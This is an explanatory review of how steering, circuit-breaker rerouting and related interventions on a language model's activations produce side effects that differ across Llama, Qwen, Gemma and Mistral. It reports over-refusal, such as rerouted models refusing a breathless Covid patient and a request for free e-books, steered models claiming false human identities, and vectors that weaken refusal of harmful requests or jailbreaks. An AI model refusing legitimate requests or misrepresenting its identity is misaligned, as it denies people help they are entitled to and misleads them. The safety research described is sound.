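# Why safety interventions on a language model's internal representations work in some model families and cause damage in others

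## What are these interventions, and what counts as collateral damage?

Representation-level interventions change how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually make such a model safer by training it on examples of good answers or by giving it instructions. Representation-level methods instead strengthen, weaken or scramble the internal pattern that accompanies, say, a harmful request or a flattering reply. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys much of this work and lists reduced performance among its risks. A method that leaves one developer's model nearly intact can make another developer's model refuse harmless requests, lose skills or write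 gibberish.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in several common models with about 7 billion parameters). The vector passes through a stack of layers, around 30 in models of that size. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

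An activation, or hidden representation, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so a change made at layer 13 remains for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. Neurons must pass their results through the stream, so they share its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about 100 to 1.

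### A behaviour as a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two points is an arrow with a direction and a length. Treating a behaviour as a direction means assuming that texts showing the behaviour have activations further in that direction than texts that do not.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built such vectors for Meta's chat model Llama 2, including one for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. They wrote out each of a large set of multiple-choice questions twice, ending once with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at that letter in both versions, subtracted the other answer's activation from the sycophantic one's, and averaged the differences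 over all the questions. The two versions share a topic and wording, so these mostly cancel, leaving mostly the behaviour. Adding the resulting vector made the model respond enthusiastically to a proposal to eat nothing but dessert, while subtracting it made the model explain why the diet would be unhealthy.

These interventions assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much better support for a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, than for a strong version, in which all of them are. They also discuss superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so pushing an activation along one also moves it along others. This is one reason to expect side effects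 from any such intervention.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one Llama and one Qwen model, a single direction was enough to control the refusals that safety training produces, but that direction did not capture refusal in general. In the Qwen model, several distinct directions worked about equally well. A "refusal direction" can therefore be used to control the behaviour, but it is not necessarily the only place where the model stores it.

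### Four kinds of intervention

In steering, the developer adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model processes text, without changing the model's weights (its learned parameters). The strength can vary from one request to the next, and the side effects end when the developer stops adding the vector.

Rerouting, also called circuit breaking, is a kind of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. It pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those on ordinary text in place. This is meant to prevent the model from completing a harmful answer even when a user has found a way around its refusals.

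Unlearning by misdirection is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on texts about the unwanted subject, called the forget set, toward a random vector. It uses a second collection of texts, the retain set, to keep the model unchanged on everything else.

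Model editing changes a few weights so that the model states a chosen fact differently, such as the name of a country's new president. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, trace the idea to papers from 2020 and 2021. Editing is usually used for correction rather than safety, but researchers have measured its side effects for longer than those of the other interventions. Their criteria for a successful edit include locality, which means that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. One method that Yao and colleagues tested produced the new fact in 99.9 percent of cases but left only about 1 percent of unrelated answers unchanged.

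### How strong is a push?

In its basic form, steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the behaviour.

α means little by itself because activations have very different lengths in different models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the average activation length near the middle of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was 9.4 in Llama 3.1, 10.4 in Mistral, 267 in Qwen2.5 and 403 in Gemma 2. An added vector of length 5 would be about half as long as a typical activation in Llama 3.1 and about 1 percent as long in Gemma 2. The added vector's relative length matters, rather than its absolute length, because each layer rescales the combined vector to a standard size before computing with it.

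Relative dose expresses this proportion:

relative dose = length of αv ÷ usual length of h at that layer

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the usual length as the average length of activations from unsteered text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales each push to the length of the activation that receives it. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), an α of 60 in a Qwen model and an α of 2 in a Llama model gave the same relative dose, about 0.14, and had the same qualitative effects, so comparing raw values of α can be misleading. Part of the gap in α arose because the Qwen model was compressed to 4 bits per weight, which raised the length of its activations from about 50 to about 430. The averages from Bhandari and Wade also pool compressed and uncompressed runs, so they are not fixed properties of the four models.

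Using raw strengths can even produce a false trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model toward concepts such as Paris. At a fixed raw strength, larger models seemed easier to steer. But that strength ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length across the models, with no clear relation to model size. The apparent trend also depended on which layer they chose and how they scored the effect, and correcting any one of these choices removed it.

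Interventions with the same relative dose can still differ, because researchers apply them at different places in the text. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Bhandari and Wade added theirs only at the last position. When Bhandari and Wade tested their vector on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed flat at every strength if they added it only at the last position, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 if they added it at all positions.

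Rerouting, misdirection and editing have no α to adjust at run time, but one can still measure their relative dose by running the same text through the original and altered models and comparing the activations.

### Kinds of damage

Collateral damage is any unintended change in a model's abilities, fluency or other behaviour that an intervention causes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the side effects of steering into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. Separating false refusals from other changes in behaviour gives four kinds. For example, a bank that steers its customer-service assistant away from flattery could cause any of these.

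The assistant might lose knowledge or reasoning ability. For example, it might write as well as before but miscalculate the monthly payment on a loan. Researchers test for this with benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and the result depends heavily on which benchmark they pick. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K still fell by about 10 points on average. Each condition used only 64 problems, and in 42 of the 56 conditions the drop was within the margin of error, so the average is better evidence than any single condition.

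An intervention can damage a model's fluency. For example, an assistant might begin a sensible reply about overdraft fees and then repeat "the fee the fee the fee" until the system cuts it off. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of a model's reasoning, a strong push toward longer reasoning produced text that ran on to the limit, and a strong push toward shorter reasoning produced empty answers. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A sharp rise in perplexity after an intervention is a sign of damage. Models that split text into tokens differently have perplexities on different scales, so Raj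 compares each steered model only with its own unsteered version.

Multiple-choice tests can miss broken fluency, because the model never has to write a paragraph. Panickssery and colleagues saw little change in MMLU scores under steering, but they had to limit the steering strength because larger multipliers visibly degraded the model's open-ended answers.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. For example, a customer asks how to kill a standing order, and the assistant replies that it cannot help with killing. Tests for over-refusal need harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests.

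Finally, unrelated behaviour might change. The assistant might stop flattering customers, as intended, but also stop telling them when it is unsure of an answer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward some 50 behaviours each and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a statistically significant side effect. The effects were not always symmetric. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Not all of these unintended changes are harmful.

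One further measure cuts across all four kinds. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, p, with those of the changed model, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. It takes little compute and needs no reference answers, but it measures only how much the predictions change, not what kind of change occurs. Raj showed this by tuning random vectors until they caused the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the learned steering vectors. The learned vectors shifted the probability of the intended behaviour by about 12 percentage points on average, while the random ones shifted it by almost nothing.

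### Model families

A model family is a developer's line of models that largely share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training recipe. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models appear repeatedly in this research. The architecture is the number and size of the layers and how they connect. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The training recipe includes the data from which the model first learns to predict text, and post-training, which then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them.

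Two model families differ in network shape, training data, tokenizer and post-training all at once. If the same relative dose ruins arithmetic in a Qwen model but leaves it intact in a Llama model, we can't tell from that comparison alone which of these differences, or which combination, is the cause. Raj kept the number of parameters roughly equal across four models from three families, so size is unlikely to explain differences among them. But the Qwen model has 28 layers where the others have 32, narrower activations, and its own tokenizer and post-training.

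Comparing models within one family leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference, but still more than one. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have the same number of layers and the same width, but they organise attention differently and were trained differently. Models of different sizes within a single release can differ in other ways too. Wu and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models they compared came from separate training runs, so any trend across them could also reflect differences in data or training recipe.

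## How much do the effects and costs of steering differ between model families?

Steering is the easiest of these interventions to compare across model families because it doesn't change the weights and takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Most comparisons use their method, contrastive activation addition. Researchers have to choose the layer and steering strength again for each new model, and the right choices differ between families.

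### How contrastive activation addition works

The method starts from the paired multiple-choice questions described earlier. Panickssery and colleagues collected them for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making up facts).

For each behaviour, the steering vector is the mean difference between the activations of the two versions:

v = (1/N) · Σ [ a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer) ]

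N is the number of questions, the matching answer is the one that shows the behaviour, and a is the activation at the answer letter in one layer. An older method subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, and it worked inconsistently across behaviours. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels more of what is specific to any one question.

Every layer gives its own vector, so the next step is to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues added each layer's vector with a multiplier of +1, then −1, and measured how far the answers to 50 new questions moved. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suspect the model has already used the relevant information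 by that layer.

The last choice is how strongly to steer. Panickssery and colleagues scaled all seven vectors to the same length, then tried a range of multipliers. Even a multiplier of 1 could lower the larger model's performance on a two-option version of MMLU. Without steering, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which the researchers regard as no significant effect. But guessing would give 0.50, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. For six of the seven behaviours, subtracting the vector gave a lower score than adding it, so the damage depends on the direction of steering as well as its strength.

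### Task steering in 14 families

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on a handful of models. The methods steer a model toward a task or toward factual answers. They are not safety methods, but like safety interventions, they rely on assumptions about where in the network the relevant computation happens.

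One of them, DoLa, is a contrast-decoding method meant to make answers more factual. It converts the activation at an earlier layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and scores each plausible token x by

score(x) = log( p_final(x) / p_early(x) )

A token scores highly if its probability grows between the two layers. DoLa argues that this growth should favour true answers because factual knowledge enters in the later layers.

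Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. With DoLa, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 preferred the true answer on 32 percent of questions, up from 26 percent. Of the other nine models, only Pythia improved, from 23 to 26 percent, and it lost 3 points on a second test of factual accuracy. Five models did not change and three got worse, including the largest Qwen 2 model, which fell from 44 to 39 percent. Llama 1's gain did not carry over to Llama 2 or Llama 3, later releases from the same developer.

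This is probably because the assumption about layers does not hold. When Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of true and false answers through the layers, both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore does little to separate true answers from false ones.

Function vectors are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. After ten lines such as "France: Paris", a model will usually complete "Japan:" with "Tokyo". To build the vector, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component, over many such prompts. They sum these averages and add the result to the residual stream while the model processes "Japan:" without any examples. If the vector encodes the task, the model should still answer "Tokyo".

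Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation, and compared the results with each model's accuracy after five worked examples. At default settings, the vector reached 90 percent of that accuracy in 20 percent of the model-task pairs. Searching over the number of attention heads and the steering strength raised this share to 52 percent, which is optimistic because it counts the best result over all settings. In 24 percent of pairs, no setting reached even half of the five-example accuracy.

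The best settings also varied. In the original work on function vectors, about 10 heads were enough in GPT-J, an older model. For capitals in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had little effect until it combined 128 of the model's 1,024 heads. On average, post-training made function vectors work better but made task vectors, a related method that overwrites an activation instead of adding to it, work worse. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other features, and found no pattern that separated the successes from the failures.

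### Steering within a capability budget

The 36-model comparison mostly covers whether steering works, and much less what else it damages. Raj measured both for contrastive activation addition, using the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj tested how far steering could push a behaviour before the model lost more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a scene).

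Raj built each vector from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer, first scanning every layer and then trying nine strengths from −2 to +2 at each of the nine layers around the best one. Raj considered capability only after fixing the layer. Among the strengths whose accuracy loss stayed within the budget on all three tests, even at the worse end of the 95 percent confidence interval, Raj kept the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. If none qualified, Raj set the strength to zero.

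Raj then tested the chosen layer and strength, unchanged, on new questions. If a setting failed this final test, Raj counted it as a failure and did not pick a replacement. Without this rule, a setting could look harmless only because it happened to do well on the questions used to choose it.

The best layers for steering lay at about 0.35 to 0.52 of the model's depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but at 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. Someone who tuned the method on a Llama model and steered Qwen2.5 at the same relative depth would miss the best layer for all seven behaviours. Raj chose layers only for their effect on behaviour, so steering at other layers might do less harm.

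Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 settings for each budget. A setting survived if it still moved the behaviour in the intended direction on the new questions and stayed within the budget on all three tests.

| Allowed loss on each test | Settings with a nonzero push | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
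| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings moved the behaviour, but only 9 kept their losses within the limit. Some of these failures may be due to sampling error rather than a real loss of accuracy. Suppose a push changes 6 percent of the answers to 1,500 MMLU questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the margin of error is more than 1 point, so the setting fails. Raj gives a similar warning about the strictest budget.

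The budgets limited losses only on the three chosen tests. At the settings selected under the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent on average, in addition to the 10-point average drop on GSM8K mentioned earlier. Both effects tended to grow with relative dose. The rank correlation between relative dose and the rise in perplexity was 0.82, where 1 would mean that a larger dose always went with a larger rise.

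Raj also had each model write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, without steering and with steering in each direction. Raj reran any answer that hit the length limit, this time with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Twelve answers still did not end, all from Llama 3.1. Seven were among the 24 answers with steering away from refusal, and five were among the 24 with steering toward hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point budget when Raj selected them. Raj left these 12 answers out of the behaviour scores, so the scores understate how much damage steering could do in Llama 3.1.

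Llama 3.1 did best in another experiment, however. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and applied them to questions about language-processing research, and vice versa. Raj steered in two directions each time, which gave four tests per model. The effect carried over to the other topic with statistical support in all four tests in Llama 3.1, three in Qwen2.5, and one each in Llama 2 and Mistral.

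### Can the survival rates rank two families?

At the 3-point budget, 12 of 14 settings (86 percent) survived in Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 (57 percent) in Mistral, the highest and lowest counts among the four models. These counts are not enough to rank the two models, let alone their families. If the two models had the same survival rate, a gap at least this large would occur with probability 0.21 by Fisher's exact test. The 95 percent confidence intervals also overlap widely, at roughly 57 to 98 percent for Qwen2.5 and 29 to 82 percent for Mistral.

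Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the 14 settings as independent. The two directions for each behaviour use the same vector and layer, and all 14 settings are tested on the same capability questions. Qwen2.5 and Mistral are also the extremes of four models, and the highest and lowest of four noisy results usually differ noticeably. If the true rates were 57 and 86 percent, a study would need about 40 independent settings per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

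The order also depends on the budget. With a budget of 1 point, 4 of Mistral's 5 nonzero settings survived, against 5 of 19 in the other three models together. Steering also had a larger effect in Mistral than in Qwen2.5. Across all the nonzero settings that Raj selected, it shifted the probability of the intended answer by about 16 percentage points in Mistral and 8 in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 might therefore have kept its abilities more often partly because steering changed it less. A fair ranking would compare the damage at equal effect on the behaviour, using several models from each family.

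The difference in best layer is much better supported. All seven layers chosen for Qwen2.5 were deeper, relative to the model's size, than any of the 21 chosen for the other models.

### Persona vectors and side effects on refusal

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract one automatically from a written description of a trait. The vector is the difference between the means of two groups of activations. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) built vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B.

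When Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors while the models wrote, the targeted trait fell below 6 percent in every model. Coherence, a score for whether the answers make sense, stayed above 89 percent in five of the six combinations of model and trait, but fell to 40 percent for hallucination in Llama 3.1 at the highest strength. Each result comes from a single run. They also gave the models equal coefficients, which may not mean equal relative doses.

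They were mainly interested in preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. For example, if the fine-tuning data would make a model more sycophantic, adding the sycophancy vector during training already produces that trait, so the weights change less in that direction. In all three models, coherence held steady or improved slightly and MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so these two measures alone would have shown almost no side effects.

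Refusals did change, however. With the hallucination vector, the models complied with fewer of the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench. Compliance fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama 3.1, from 72 to 4 percent in the smaller Qwen2.5 and from 91 to 6 percent in the larger one. Much of this drop may come from the vector counteracting damage from the training data, which had made the models unusually compliant. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and differed between tests. Compliance on HarmBench rose from 8 to 12 percent in Llama 3.1 and fell from 20 to 14 percent in the smaller Qwen2.5. It did not change in the larger Qwen2.5, but that model's compliance with unsafe requests on another safety test, XSTest, rose from 42 to 59 percent.

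Steering that isn't aimed at refusal can also change how often a model refuses requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families toward traits not chosen for any link to refusal. Some vectors made the models comply with more harmful requests, and others with fewer. In the Qwen models, one vector that increased refusals of harmful requests also sharply increased refusals of harmless ones.

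Larger Qwen models tended to shift more than smaller ones when the harmful request was inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The trend was uneven and did not appear for plain requests. Li and colleagues used the same multipliers for every model size, so the trend still needs to be checked for differences in relative dose, as Wu, Zhao and Chen did in their own experiments.

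### Activation capping in larger models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its average activation for each. They then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average activation of the model's ordinary answers. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play toward the model's usual helpful persona.

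Steering the models away from the assistant end had different effects in the three families. Llama was the most likely to take on another identity, and its identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, and in one case it invented a birthplace in São Paulo. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and usually took on nonhuman identities instead. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues scaled their vectors to each model's average activation length, so differences in that length do not explain these results.

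Ordinary steering changes every activation that it reaches, including those that need no correction. Activation capping changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the assistant end:

h′ = h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 )

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is a fixed minimum for that position. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, h·v − τ is 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, h·v − τ is −2, and the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5.

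Lu and colleagues applied this capping to Qwen and Llama at every token. In both models, it worked best with τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in a large sample of ordinary and role-played answers. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Both ranges centre a little under four-fifths of the way through the model, so the large difference in depth that Raj found between Qwen2.5 and the older Llama models does not appear here. But Llama needed capping at twice as many layers.

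Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is the best evidence here that one method can work in two families with little loss of ability, if researchers tune it for each model. A result from Raj's procedure would be stronger evidence, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and minimum using the same kinds of jailbreaks and tests on which they report success. They then tried the chosen settings on a few long conversations, and capping reduced harmful behaviour there too.

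Small side effects are also hard to measure. When Lu and colleagues repeated some of their work with different software for running the models, scores were consistently 2 to 3 percent lower. If the steered and unsteered models ran on different software, a difference of that size could hide a small side effect or look like one.

A setting that works for a model in English may not suit the same model in another language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.89, so noise is unlikely to explain the 0.38.

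Yoo and colleagues also found that the model's ordinary English answers were, on average, above the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set using English text, while the averages for all 30 other languages were below it. A cap that enforces this minimum would therefore leave a typical English answer alone but alter typical answers in every other language they studied, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. They did not measure whether this makes the answers worse, but tests in English could not reveal any such damage.

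The effects of steering may also depend on the persona the model has adopted. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait differ when the model plays different characters. A vector built from the default assistant might therefore work less well during role-play, when a developer may most need it.

There is less evidence from developers who steer their own models. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered one of the company's Claude models. According to da Silva and colleagues' summary of that study, targeted steering often caused unpredictable behaviour and harmed the model's general capabilities. Lu and colleagues, several of whom also work at Anthropic, studied the Assistant Axis in three open models from other developers. None of the three was a frontier model or a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token to only a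 few of its many sub-networks). Qwen 3 can reason at length before answering, but Lu and colleagues switched that mode off. They name frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models as the next ones to test.

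## Does rerouting harmful representations keep its low cost on other models?

Unlike steering, rerouting changes a model's weights, so any side effects can affect every request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found almost no loss of ability. Later tests, which added two Qwen models, mostly found the same for knowledge, mathematics and code. But all four chat models refused far more harmless requests after rerouting.

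### The training objective

The method uses two sets of text. The harmful set contains dangerous requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous. At each training step, Zou and colleagues ran a batch from each set through both the frozen original model and the copy being trained, then compared the two models' activations.

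For harmful text, the penalty is

L_harm = max( 0, cos(h_old, h_new) )

Training therefore turns the new activation away from the old one until the two are at right angles, where the cosine is 0. Turning it further doesn't lower the loss, because the loss uses the maximum of the cosine and 0.

For retained text, the penalty is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖

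It is zero only if the activation has not changed at all.

The total loss combines them with weights that shift during training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_retain

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the start, all the weight is on disrupting harmful text. The weight on retained text then grows steadily until the two weights are equal at the last step.

The coefficient α multiplies both penalties, so it sets the overall strength of the loss but not the balance between them. That balance also depends on the model, because L_retain is an absolute distance and activation vectors have much larger norms in some model families than in others.

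Zou and colleagues applied the penalties at layers 10 and 20 of 32. They trained low-rank adapters in layers 0 to 20 instead of changing the weights directly, and found that this made training more stable and preserved ordinary behaviour better. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

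Even the first two models needed different treatment. Zou and colleagues set α to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama 3. Because Llama 3 refuses many harmful requests, a dangerous request may not produce the activations that the method is meant to disrupt, so they removed the request from some harmful examples and left only the answer. They also added refusals to the retain set, because Llama 3 lost some general ability without them. When they instead pushed activations toward a fixed random vector, training failed on Llama 3 but worked on Mistral, though Mistral lost some ability.

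### Why success can look like gibberish

The harmful-text penalty pushes an activation away from one direction without specifying a new one. A 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to any given vector, and the later layers haven't been trained on most of the activations they might now receive. A rerouted model that is pushed into a harmful answer often starts the answer and then switches to meaningless text, which counts as a success for this method.

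The cosine also does not measure the length of activations. Zou and colleagues found that activations on harmful text often became much longer after rerouting in both models, although the objective does not reward this. On one prompt, the growth was clear at layer 20 but small at layer 10.

Because rerouted models can be expected to produce gibberish, the evaluation counted an answer as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases or had unusually high perplexity. The reported refusal rates therefore include both polite refusals and broken text.

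The same disruption can affect harmless text. The adapters act on every prompt's activations without a separate check for whether the request is dangerous, so they may similarly disrupt a harmless prompt whose activations resemble those of a harmful one. The retain penalty prevents this only for prompts similar to those in the retain set.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different Lu from the one behind the Assistant Axis) studied this problem in *X-Boundary*. One of their examples is a question about how methamphetamine harms the body, which is reasonable to ask but shares its subject with requests for making the drug. When they plotted activations from layer 10 of a rerouted Llama 3, some harmless borderline prompts lay among the harmful ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances.

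Their training experiments are better evidence. For Qwen2.5 7B, they first added prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, to the retain set. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 34 to 6 percent, but refusals on XSTest fell only from 20 to 18 percent.

Adding a third penalty reduced refusals on XSTest to 10 percent. The penalty pushes the activations of refusals to be at right angles to those of harmless borderline prompts. Because rerouting moves most harmful text toward refusals, the penalty also separates harmful text from the borderline prompts. The result supports the view that a badly drawn boundary causes much of the over-refusal. Adding more borderline data alone was a poor substitute because it also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

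### The original scores and an independent check

In 2024, Zou and colleagues reported that after rerouting, the average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00.

These averages don't show that scores on HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, fell by 2.2 points in Mistral and 1.8 in Llama 3. The test has about 10,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain both drops.

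The method also caused little or no loss of performance in two other settings. A Mistral-based model that processes images stayed within about half a point of its original score on two image benchmarks. Llama 3's score on a function-calling benchmark rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent in Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent in Llama 3. For comparison, they noted that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6 percent.

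Independent researchers then tested the published Llama 3 model on prompts from OR-Bench. Refusals rose from 4 percent in the original model to 38.5 percent in the rerouted one. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9 percent of these prompts, which reversed the earlier comparison between it and the rerouted model.

The two results are compatible. On 200 WildChat requests, the same researchers found that refusals rose from 5.5 to 9 percent, close to the original finding. Few ordinary requests fall between clearly harmless and clearly harmful, so an average over ordinary requests barely reflects what happens near that boundary. Many WildChat refusals were also unrelated to danger, such as when Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters.

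The rerouted model refused someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted help getting treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused a WildChat user who asked for websites with free e-books, while the original Llama 3 suggested Project Gutenberg. Refusing some OR-Bench prompts arguably does little harm, because few people would ask something as oddly worded as how to install Python without unauthorised access.

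### The same model with a different recipe

The choice of test matters even more when the test overlaps with the training data. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the published rerouted Llama 3 model on XSTest, which was part of that model's retain set. It complied with 86 percent of the prompts, compared with 85 percent for the original model. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, compliance fell from 92 to 52 percent. Someone who used only XSTest would have concluded that rerouting did not make the model refuse more harmless prompts.

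Yousefpour and colleagues also rerouted Llama 3 themselves, using their own data, 200 training steps instead of 150, and a higher α of 15. Their version complied with 89 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 37 points more than the published model. Its average compliance over eight tests with harmful requests was almost the same as the published model's (8.6 and 8.0 percent). The new recipe therefore increased compliance with harmless prompts without a change of model family, although part of the gain may be because some of the training data came from WildJailbreak.

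In Mistral, their version complied with 98 percent of these harmless prompts, compared with 82 percent for the published version. But it also complied with more harmful requests, 19 percent compared with 12, so weaker rerouting may explain part of the improvement on harmless prompts.

### Results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen

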